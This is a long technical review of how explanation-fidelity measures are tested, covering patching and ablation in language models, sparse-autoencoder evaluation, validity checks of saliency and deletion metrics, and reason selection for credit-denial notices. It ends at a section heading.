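Ablation is the deletion test applied inside the model. The tester replaces a component's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another prompt, and records how the output changes. The last option, usually called activation patching, has the advantage of using a value that the component really produces.

Patching every component takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects in a few runs by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. These estimates are attribution scores, so comparing them with the effects measured by patching is Single Deletion with components as the features.

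*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) made this comparison for attention heads in several models. It used Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.35 for one model to 0.72 for another, so about 68% to 86% of pairs were in the same order. On GPT-2's name-completion task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. But one well-known head, which detects repeated words, ranked 7th by measured effect and 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. A correction that allows for curvature moved the head to 12th.

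Testing a whole circuit means ablating everything outside it, so the replacement value matters even more. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took published circuits for four tasks and planted circuits for ten more, then swapped some of their parts for others to make many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked on new prompts how often it gave the full model's answer, or a valid answer for the year-comparison task. The table gives the share of pairs of circuits in which the one with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

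| Task | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year-comparison task, scoring with zeros did no better than chance, and the wrongly preferred circuits were about 26 percentage points less accurate. However, the check on new prompts always used values from other prompts, which favours the first column. The errors in that column were mostly small, averaging 1 to 4 points on 100 test prompts, so some may be noise. Among circuits found by four real methods, the error rate with values from other prompts was higher, between 13.2% and 24.4%.

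Geng and colleagues blame the altered signals that the remaining components receive. To test this, they restored selected original signals in 100 persistent errors, and the preference reversed in 96 of them.

### SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* applies the deletion test to the features of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small's layer 7 activations. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, and the inputs are one-sentence film reviews. The paper trains two simple classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict whether a review is positive from the features at its last token. It then uses SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output.

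The experimenters converted GPT-2's activations into features, changed one feature, converted the features back into activations and let the model continue. They changed the feature either by setting it to zero or by adding a fixed amount to it, which is called steering. They then measured the change in the difference between two of GPT-2's logits, the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The size of this change measures the feature's importance, and its sign gives the direction of the feature's effect.

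These are the rank correlations between the scores, averaged over 2,000 reviews, and the effects of steering 116 features.

| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural classifier | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but not of the direction of their effect. The classifier's weights indicated direction but not importance, so the study recommends testing the two separately.

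Averaging probably explains much of SHAP's failure to identify the direction of a feature's effect. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average value in the 2,000 reviews and its average value in the 100 baseline reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the sign of that difference, and therefore of the score, is largely due to chance.

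Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem and did better on direction, although their correlation with the measured direction was still weak. Among features active in a review, it was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural one. The correlations for the averaged scores were −0.31 and −0.44. The individual scores were no better on importance.

The study also edited sentences to create a test with a known answer. One edit deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, and the other added a sentiment clause to the end of a neutral sentence. The study then measured whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activations had changed than to random others. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions, but for deletions it was about the same as guessing, at 0.520 with individual scores and 0.509 with averaged ones. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, since its logits moved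 the expected way in 77% of them.

The study suggests this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and concludes that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. Position may be a simpler explanation, because the scores describe the last token and the added clause was at the end of the sentence, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere. The averaged scores also reached 0.792 for insertions even though they are the same for every sentence, so the insertion result doesn't show that SHAP can explain a particular sentence.

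These results come from one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task. The SHAP scores explain the classifiers, while the interventions test GPT-2. A low correlation may therefore mean that the classifiers and GPT-2 use the features differently, and SHAP could still have described the classifiers perfectly.

### Reconstruction error and substituted loss

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is the mean squared error between the original activations x and their reconstruction x̂. The share of the variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained is 1 minus R-squared.

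Squared error weights every direction in the activations equally, although the model's later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose the activations are (100, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Reconstructions of (99, 1) and (100, 0) both have a squared error of 1, but only the second changes the number those layers use. Researchers therefore also replace the original activations with the reconstruction, run the later layers, and measure how much the model's loss increases. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

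In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A few huge activations put about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance in the other directions, which held only about 0.11% of the total. Substituting the reconstruction for the original activations raised the loss by 0.115, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 11%.

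They also tried whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that the dominant direction no longer swamps the others.

| Model and autoencoder | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained, outside the main direction | Loss after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, standard | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, whitened | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| GPT-2, standard | 0.435% | 13.7% | 4.114 |
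| GPT-2, whitened | 0.492% | 13.4% | 4.136 |

On Qwen, whitening made the total error 2.4 times larger but lowered the loss. The error excluding the main direction agreed with the loss on Qwen but not on GPT-2, where whitening slightly lowered that error and raised the loss, so neither error is a safe substitute for measuring the loss.

An autoencoder can also have a low reconstruction error without having found the right features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on a toy model whose true features were known. Autoencoders limited to too few features at a time had a lower squared error than one built from the true features, because they blended features that tend to occur together.

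The dominant direction also distorts ablation. Delisle and Tan ranked autoencoder features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. On GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The autoencoder builds the dominant direction from many features whose other parts cancel out, so deleting one of them disrupts the cancellation. The loss does rise, but the increase mainly reflects how that autoencoder happened to divide up the direction. When Delisle and Tan excluded features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, 77.5% of the new top 50 had a match.

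### Predicting activations from a description

Many explanations of a neuron (a single unit inside the network) or an autoencoder feature are just short descriptions, such as "words about sport". One early scoring method, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares with others, measures the share of the neuron's most activating texts that fit the description. This method doesn't penalize vagueness, so the description "text" would get a perfect score.

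OpenAI introduced a stricter score in 2023. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from five strongly activating excerpts. Then GPT-4 received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation at each token of new text. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives the score as

score = corr(predicted activations, actual activations)

where corr is the Pearson correlation. OpenAI scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 reached 0.8.

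Because the score is a correlation, the predictions don't need to be in the same units as the activations. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the predicting model predicts each activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper found that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variation in scores, so results from different pipelines are hard to compare.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe autoencoder features. The existing reference descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the real activations, and some of the trained models scored higher. Agreement with these reference descriptions would therefore be a poor test of fidelity.

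A predictor can also score well without using the description by guessing the middle token, because test excerpts often have their strongest activation there. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) removed this clue by cutting excerpts at random points. Over 49 features, the average correlation was 0.331 with the real description and 0.013 with one belonging to another feature, so the descriptions evidently carried information. In a related test, where a language model judges whether marked words fit a description, checking whether the middle word was marked beat the language models. Any such score should include a test with descriptions shuffled between features, which is an easy control to run.

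Even a perfect score would show only that the description captures when a neuron is active, not what later layers do with the activation. The features with the largest measured effects are also sometimes the hardest to describe. Delisle and Tan tested whether descriptions could predict when a feature was active in another language model, Pythia-1.4B. The AUROC was 0.773 for random features but only 0.551 for the 100 features whose deletion raised the loss most. After they removed the dominant direction and retrained the autoencoder, the AUROC for the top 100 rose to 0.732.

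## Experiments that test the measures themselves

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. A scale that shows a different weight every minute can't be valid either, so a reliability check can rule out a measure but can't prove it valid. To check validity, testers need explanations whose fidelity they already know.

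### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used reliability checks that psychologists apply to questionnaires. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. On all 10,000 test images, they compared four saliency methods: the size of the gradient, input × gradient, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes importance backwards through the layers. As a control, they added an edge detector, which highlights the outlines in a picture without using the network, so it should rank last on any valid measure.

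The experiments tested Single Deletion and two versions of sequential deletion, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. Single Deletion used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels, out of 1,024, in every image. One run replaced deleted pixels with the dataset average, and another replaced them with random colours.

The average single-deletion correlation was close to zero for every explainer, and lowest for the edge detector. This may be due as much to deleting single pixels as to the explainers. The network was more than 99% confident about 59% of the images, and deleting one pixel from such an image will rarely change the probability by much.

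To see whether a measure ranked the explainers in the same order for different images, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The sequential figures here are for 100 deleted pixels.

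| Measure | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Deletion | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Sequential, most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Sequential, least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

An α of 0.04 means that the rankings disagreed 96% as much as random ones would. Part of this disagreement is sampling error. A correlation calculated from 100 pixels has a random error of about 0.1, enough to hide small differences between explainers when all the correlations are near zero. Different explainers may also work well on different images, in which case even a perfect measure would have a low α.

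Sequential deletion had a clearer problem with validity. When deletion starts with the pixels an explanation ranks least important, the network's confidence should stay high longest for the best explanation. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best on this test, and input × gradient scored worst. But input × gradient came first when deletion started with the most important pixels and replaced them with the average colour. SHAP came first when the replacement colours were random.

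Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps give low scores to large plain areas, which can be deleted without much effect on the prediction. Input × gradient and SHAP also produce negative scores. Deleting the most negative pixels should raise the network's confidence, but confidence of 99% can barely rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 80% or less, both methods did better than a random order.

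The measures also agreed poorly with each other. Across images, the correlation between Single Deletion and sequential deletion with the most important pixels first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. With the least important pixels first, it ranged from −0.22 to −0.09. A low score is good in that version, so the negative values indicate weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues treat them as a further conflict.

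The experiment covered one network and one task. Tomsett and colleagues say it shows that these measures can be unreliable, not that they are unreliable in general, and advise others to repeat the checks on their own models and data.

### Newer evidence on consistency

Results on tabular data are more encouraging. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared importance scores from SHAP and LIME with how sensitive the model was to each feature, averaging over several models that performed about equally well. The rank correlations were between 0.6 and 0.7 on California house prices and about 0.3 on wine quality, while those for random scores averaged about zero. The wine data's eleven chemical features are correlated, which makes them harder to rank. The test isn't identical to the one from 2019, but the higher correlations fit the suspicion that single pixels caused much of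 the problem.

Saifullah and colleagues partly revise the earlier finding that fidelity measures disagree. In their document benchmark, several measures agreed moderately or strongly. Five measures, including faithfulness correlation and two forms of sequential deletion, ranked the 13 explainers in similar orders. However, the measures that delete features all used the same feature groups and baselines. Some of the agreement may come from that shared procedure, and measures that share a flaw can give the same wrong result.

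Two measures in the benchmark were not useful. One was a yes-or-no version of monotonicity, which gives 1 if the output moves steadily in the expected direction as features change and 0 otherwise. Slight noise broke the pattern, so nearly every explanation scored 0. The other was infidelity with random noise as the perturbation, which gave 11 of the explainers almost identical scores. Only the two attention-based methods scored differently, and this may reflect a difference in scale, because their attributions are not in the units of the model's output.

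Picard and colleagues later found the same sensitivity to replacement values with many more explainers and baselines. Sarpong and Commey still cite the 2019 experiment when they advise researchers to use several measures and report where the results differ. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that even a perfectly reliable measure may be based on a definition of faithfulness that doesn't suit its purpose.

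### Telling explanations from random numbers

A test of validity doesn't need a perfect explanation, only a pair in which one is clearly better. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, started from conflicts between measures. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one measure ranked LIME last of four explainers and word omission first, while another put LIME first and word omission last. To decide which measures to trust, they defined diagnosticity:

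D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Here F is the measure, and u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. u is the output of a real explainer, and v gives each word a random score between 0 and 1. The explainers were LIME, two versions of the gradient, two versions of Integrated Gradients, and word omission, which is occlusion with single words. The experiment used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, the transformer BERT and a convolutional network.

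A real explainer will sometimes do no better than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if u is the better explanation with probability above 1 − ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They expect ε to be small but have no way to measure it.

| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
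| Monotonicity (correlation) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Single Deletion | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the drops in probability. Sufficiency keeps only those words. Chan and colleagues recommend these two because they had the highest diagnosticity and needed few model runs.

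The 8.1% in the last row is far below what guessing would score because ties count as failures. Deleting one word rarely flips a decision, so both explanations usually score 0 and tie. A measure that ties on 90% of pairs can't score above 10%, even if it gets every other pair right.

Single Deletion's result overstates how well it works. About one-sixth of the pairs came from word omission, which passes Single Deletion by construction, so the measure should prefer it to random scores every time. Without those pairs, Single Deletion's diagnosticity would be only about 60% for BERT and 65% for the convolutional network, where guessing gives 50%. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) raises the more general concern that some fidelity measures resemble an explainer's own procedure so closely that they mostly detect the resemblance.

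Single Deletion may have failed in some cases because it compares a word's importance score with the signed change in probability, and two of the six explainers reported only the size of the importance, not its sign.

Separating an explainer from random numbers is also an easy test, because a measure could pass it every time and still be unable to separate two reasonable explainers. The graded mixtures of heatmap and noise that Zheng and colleagues used for F-Fidelity are therefore a harder test.

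### Editing what a language model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) extended diagnosticity to the reasons that language models write. Random text would make a poor comparison, so they created two edited versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, the edit might make Rihanna a researcher in one version and a lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful reason only for the first. This test comes much closer to having a known answer than one that assumes any real explainer beats random scores.

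One study tested seven measures on four tasks with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. No measure scored significantly above 50%, the level expected from guessing, on every task with both models. The most dependable measure rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the prediction changes. It scored above 50% in all eight combinations of task and model, but the difference was significant in only five.

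Ties mattered again for a measure that tests how replacing the written reasoning with dots affects the answer. On a fact-checking task, its diagnosticity was 0.8% when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 82.4% when it recorded the change in the model's prediction score. Monotonicity also did poorly with yes-or-no scoring in the document benchmark, whereas the correlation version that Chan and colleagues used was among their better measures.

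The edits didn't always work. In a task about analogies between capital cities, the edited model rated the supposedly faithful explanation as the more likely text less than half the time, so some of the "known" answers in that task may be wrong.

### Exact explanations of decision trees

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) object in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that consistency checks rest on assumptions about how a good measure should behave. They used decision trees to get a test with a known answer. A tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, so anyone can see which features it used.

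They reused two of their synthetic datasets, one with simple shapes on black backgrounds and the other with shapes on textured backgrounds. They trained a decision tree on each and applied the measures to explanations of 2,000 images from each dataset. Each explanation gave a positive score to every pixel the tree checked to make its prediction and zero to all the others. They reasoned that every measure should give a perfect result because these explanations were exact.

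| Measure | Expected result | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Single Deletion | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

According to the paper's abstract, the best measure is 30% away from the expected result, although 0.787 is only 21% away. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the measures are not reliable enough for real use.

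That conclusion is too strong, because the explanations are exact only about which pixels the tree checked. The size of each score comes from impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each question in the tree, and may not match the pixel's effect on a particular prediction.

For example, suppose a tree first checks x1. If x1 is 1, it checks x2 and outputs 9 when x2 is 1 and 5 when x2 is 0. If x1 is 0, it checks x3 and outputs 8 when x3 is 1 and 0 when x3 is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 9. Setting x1 to zero lowers it by 1, setting x2 to zero lowers it by 4, and setting x3 to zero changes nothing.

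If the four outcomes are equally common in training, the question about x1 reduces the variance of the labels by 2.25 and the question about x2 reduces it by 2. Scores of 2.25, 2 and 0 have a correlation of 0.62 with the changes of 1, 4 and 0. Adding thousands of pixels that the tree never uses, as in a real image, raises the correlation to about 0.83. A result of 0.775 could therefore come from a measure that works as intended.

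The expected results for the other two measures are also doubtful. Region perturbation is an average drop in output, so its highest possible value depends on the tree's outputs and need not be 1. Infidelity can reach 0 only if the scores are in units that predict changes in the output, and impurity scores aren't.

Unrealistic inputs probably account for some of the fall in Single Deletion from 0.775 to 0.487. Blacking out a pixel usually leaves an image with a black background unchanged. In a textured image, a black pixel can send the tree down a branch that it learned from different images. A tree should be less erratic than a neural network here, since it ignores every pixel it doesn't check. But the two datasets also produced different trees with different explanations. Deletions also change the output more often on textured images, so the mismatch between impurity and effect can lower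 the score more often. To separate these causes, a tester could keep the textured tree and replace deleted pixels with values from other training images.

### Training an explainer on the measures

If the measures are valid, training an explainer to score well on them should produce better explanations. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to score each feature of an input from 0 to 1. The network first learned to imitate explanations from existing methods, excluding explanations that did badly on any of ten fidelity measures. They then trained it to maximise faithfulness correlation, one of the measures they later used to evaluate it.

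DeepFaith had the best or joint-best average rank across the ten measures in all 12 tasks. On a dataset of 440 wholesale customers with seven features, DeepFaith had a faithfulness correlation of 0.961, compared with 0.142 for Integrated Gradients.

Training of this kind can't produce explanations better than the measure it uses. In the worked model, an explainer trained on single deletions would learn the pattern of B's scores and treat both redundant features as irrelevant. One trained on all 32 combinations of features would learn the pattern of A's scores instead.

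Guo and colleagues argue that one explanation can be the best by all ten measures. Their proof requires feature scores for which deleting a set with a higher total always changes the output at least as much as deleting a set with a lower total. No such scores exist for the worked model. Deleting x2 lowers the output by 2 and deleting x4 lowers it by 0, so x2 must score higher than x4. But deleting x2 and x3 lowers the output by 2, while deleting x3 and x4 lowers it by 3, so x4 must score higher than x2.

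The result on the customer data has a more basic problem. Two of the other measures delete features in order of importance, and one records the average drop in the output while the other records the average output that remains. For any explainer, their sum should roughly equal the model's output before deletion, which doesn't depend on the explanation.

| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | Average drop | Average remaining | Sum |
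|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 0.961 | 0.364 | 0.551 | 0.915 |
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.089 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| Occlusion | 0.168 | 0.072 | 0.495 | 0.567 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.492 | 0.566 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.516 | 0.564 |

The sum is close to 0.57 for all eight other explainers, including four not shown, but 0.915 for DeepFaith. The most likely reason is that DeepFaith's scores come from different customers or a different version of the model, so they may not be directly comparable with 0.142.

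Occlusion's score is also suspiciously low. On this dataset, faithfulness correlation deletes one feature at a time, just as occlusion does, so occlusion should score close to 1. DeepFaith scored 0.936 even without the second stage of training, when it only imitated explainers that all averaged below 0.19. LIME and KernelSHAP were at a further disadvantage because they used only 10 samples each, although 128 would have covered every combination of seven features.

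DeepFaith's advantage on this measure was much less clear for images and text. Its faithfulness correlation on images ranged from about 0.02 to 0.22. For a vision transformer that classifies retina scans, DeepFaith scored 0.217, below Integrated Gradients at 0.272 and Score-CAM, a relative of GradCAM, at 0.479.

The 0.961 is therefore only weak evidence that DeepFaith fits the test better, and it doesn't show that DeepFaith's explanations are more accurate. Guo and colleagues did not test DeepFaith on a model whose workings are known. A linear model would have been enough, because its correct scores follow directly from its weights once the tester has chosen a baseline.

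## Where the measures disagree and how to choose among them

The table below gives the scores of the four explanations of the worked model, 4x1 + 2x2 + 3 max(x3, x4). Higher correlations are better, as are lower values in the last two columns.

| Explanation | Correct features found | Names the unused x5 | Single-deletion correlation | MSE over all 32 inputs | Infidelity, single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
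| A | 4 of 4 | no | 0.89 | 1.125 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 of 4 | no | 1.00 | 6.75 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | no | 1.00 | 1,019.25 | 324 |
| D | 3 of 4 | yes | −0.66 | 9.125 | 7.3 |

B beats A on both single-deletion measures because deleting x3 or x4 alone doesn't change the output, and B gives each a score of zero. A beats B on error over all 32 inputs because B leaves out the 3 points that x3 and x4 add to most of them. C's scores differ from B's by a factor of ten. This doesn't affect correlation, so C ties with B on that measure, but it increases squared error, so C comes last on both measures that use it.

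The measures do agree that A is better than D. Disagreement about the best explanation therefore doesn't stop them from exposing a bad one.

### Two readings of a conflict

A conflict can be read as a sign that some of the measures are faulty and that researchers need to validate them before relying on them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took this view when they judged fidelity measures too unreliable for real use. This reading makes sense when the results are noisy, as they were for single pixels, or when deletion produces strange inputs.

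But neither problem affects the table above, because the model is known and every number is exact. More careful measurement would not change the results for A and B.

Shanklin and colleagues instead interpret each measure as testing a different claim. Explanation B is exactly right if its scores mean "deleting this feature alone lowers the output by this much", but wrong if they mean "add up the scores of the features present to get the output". A list of scores alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, and people can also read it as a ranking or as a shortlist of the top few features.

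Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why measures can disagree. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea but define it precisely in different ways, or they may agree on a precise quantity but estimate it with different errors. All three can occur together, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the conflict between existing measures is of the second kind, so the task is to justify a choice for a particular use.

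### What a measure has to specify

They write fidelity measures in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω; s)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input, and s is the model's output, arranged so that a higher value means more support for the decision. The tester has to choose the distribution ν of altered inputs x′ to compare with x, the rule ℓ for what counts as agreement in each comparison, and the method 𝒜 for combining the results into one number.

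| Measure | Altered inputs | Recorded for each input | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x minus a random perturbation | −(actual drop − predicted drop)² | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with a random set of n features at the baseline | the actual drop and the sum of the deleted features' scores | Pearson correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the top features | the actual drop | average |
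| Sufficiency | x with only the top features | the new output minus the original | average |

The minus sign in the first row makes higher values better. With single deletions, infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the same altered inputs, drops and scores. They differ only in how they compare and combine these values, which is enough to move C from joint first to last.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in this form. A rewritten version counts only if it ranks every pair of explanations as the original does.

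They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, input and pair of explanations, the measures rank the explanations in opposite orders. Single-deletion correlation and MSE over all inputs meet this definition because they rank A and B in opposite orders. Two versions of infidelity also meet it, since B scores better with single deletions (0 against 0.9) and A scores better over all 32 combinations (1.125 against 2.25). The name of the formula is therefore not enough to identify the test.

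Their own proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness is the drop from 20 when an explanation's top two features are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those two are kept. A good explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
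|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | x1, x2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | x2, x3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | x3, x4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure gives a different explanation the best score. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of every single-feature deletion, but keeping only x1 and x2 leaves an output of 1.

However, a single reversal makes two measures non-equivalent, so we can't infer from the proof how often they conflict in practice. Several measures ranked explainers similarly in Saifullah and colleagues' document benchmark.

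The framework is also limited to attributions and selected sets of features that explain a single prediction, and to measures that use the outputs of a fixed model. That rules out ROAR, which trains new models. It also seems to rule out scoring an explanation against the rule behind a synthetic dataset, because that comparison doesn't use the model's outputs. Model-explanation MSE isn't one of the eight measures, but it has the same structure if the explanation includes its own constant term.

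The restriction to outputs weakens one part of the argument. Shanklin and colleagues find that all eight measures use the model's behaviour as the standard of accuracy, and infer that the disagreement isn't about the concept of faithfulness. But their framework allows only measures that use this standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would disagree about the concept, and the framework can't represent that view.

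### Explaining a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a case where the law requires explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell them they have a right to ask for those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the official interpretation in its *Comment for 1002.9*.

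The law puts the fidelity of a lender's reasons ahead of their plausibility. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one. For example, the lender must disclose "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with creditworthiness.

The notice can still be brief. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders may use any method of selecting reasons that gives results substantially similar to those of either of two example methods. One picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing mark. The other compares the applicant with the average of all applicants instead.

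A 2026 amendment removed a different part of Regulation B, the "effects test" for practices with discriminatory results. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues say the duty to give reasons did not change.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo propose a procedure for selecting the reasons. It amounts to four steps.

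1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
3. Calculate Shapley values for the log-odds of default, treating each group as one feature and the reference as the baseline.
4. Report the groups with the largest values.

The values add up to the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference. Nair and colleagues rule out LIME for this task because its formula may not fit as far from the applicant as the reference is.

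The method was demonstrated on a neural network trained on simulated records of 50,000 customers. The model denies credit when the probability of default is above 25%. The reference profile sets each feature to its 75th percentile and has a default probability of 1.6%.

| Group | Applicant 1 (29.4% risk) | Applicant 2 (85.8% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 |
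| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |

The first applicant's main reasons are credit history and inquiries, and the second's are late payments and credit history. Grouping affects the second result. When Nair and colleagues scored the features separately, two measures of late payment got 1.850 and 1.712, ahead of credit history at 1.565, so a notice with two reasons would have listed late payments twice and left out credit history.

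Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of a given length, this selection rule always chooses the one with the highest score on a form of faithfulness correlation. To compute the score, a tester replaces random sets of groups with the reference's values, records each drop in log-odds, and correlates the drops with the share of the notice's reasons that were in each set. With five groups, sets of one and sets of four each get 30% of the weight, and sets of two and sets of three each get 20%.

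A top score on this test follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the procedure is right. The equivalence is useful because it shows which choices need justification. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of these choices, the reference profile and the treatment of interactions, and leave the others for future work.

They argue that the reference profile should be close to the approval line, because a denial notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should help the applicant see where they fell short. The first official example also uses people near the passing mark.

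The choice of reference matters a lot for the first applicant above. The approval cutoff, a 25% risk, is a log-odds of −1.10, and the applicant's was −0.88, so they missed approval by 0.22. The reference was at −4.12, so the procedure divided up a gap of 3.24, most of which the applicant didn't need to close. Nair and colleagues' method would work equally well with a closer reference, and they discuss several. The law doesn't require a closer reference, since the second official example compares the applicant with everybody.

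Even among people near the approval cutoff, the choice of comparison group can change the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the applicant's leading reason for denial was delinquency. With the same model, but a comparison group of narrow passers whose delinquency histories were more similar to the applicant's, the leading reason was revolving credit use, because that group used only 27% on average. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley formula doesn't determine which comparison to use.

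The legal setting doesn't settle how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but nothing separately. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

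Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. This happens with x3 and x4 in the worked model. The conflict is less serious if the notice has room for four reasons, since all four factors in the example would fit.

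### Choosing a measure for a purpose

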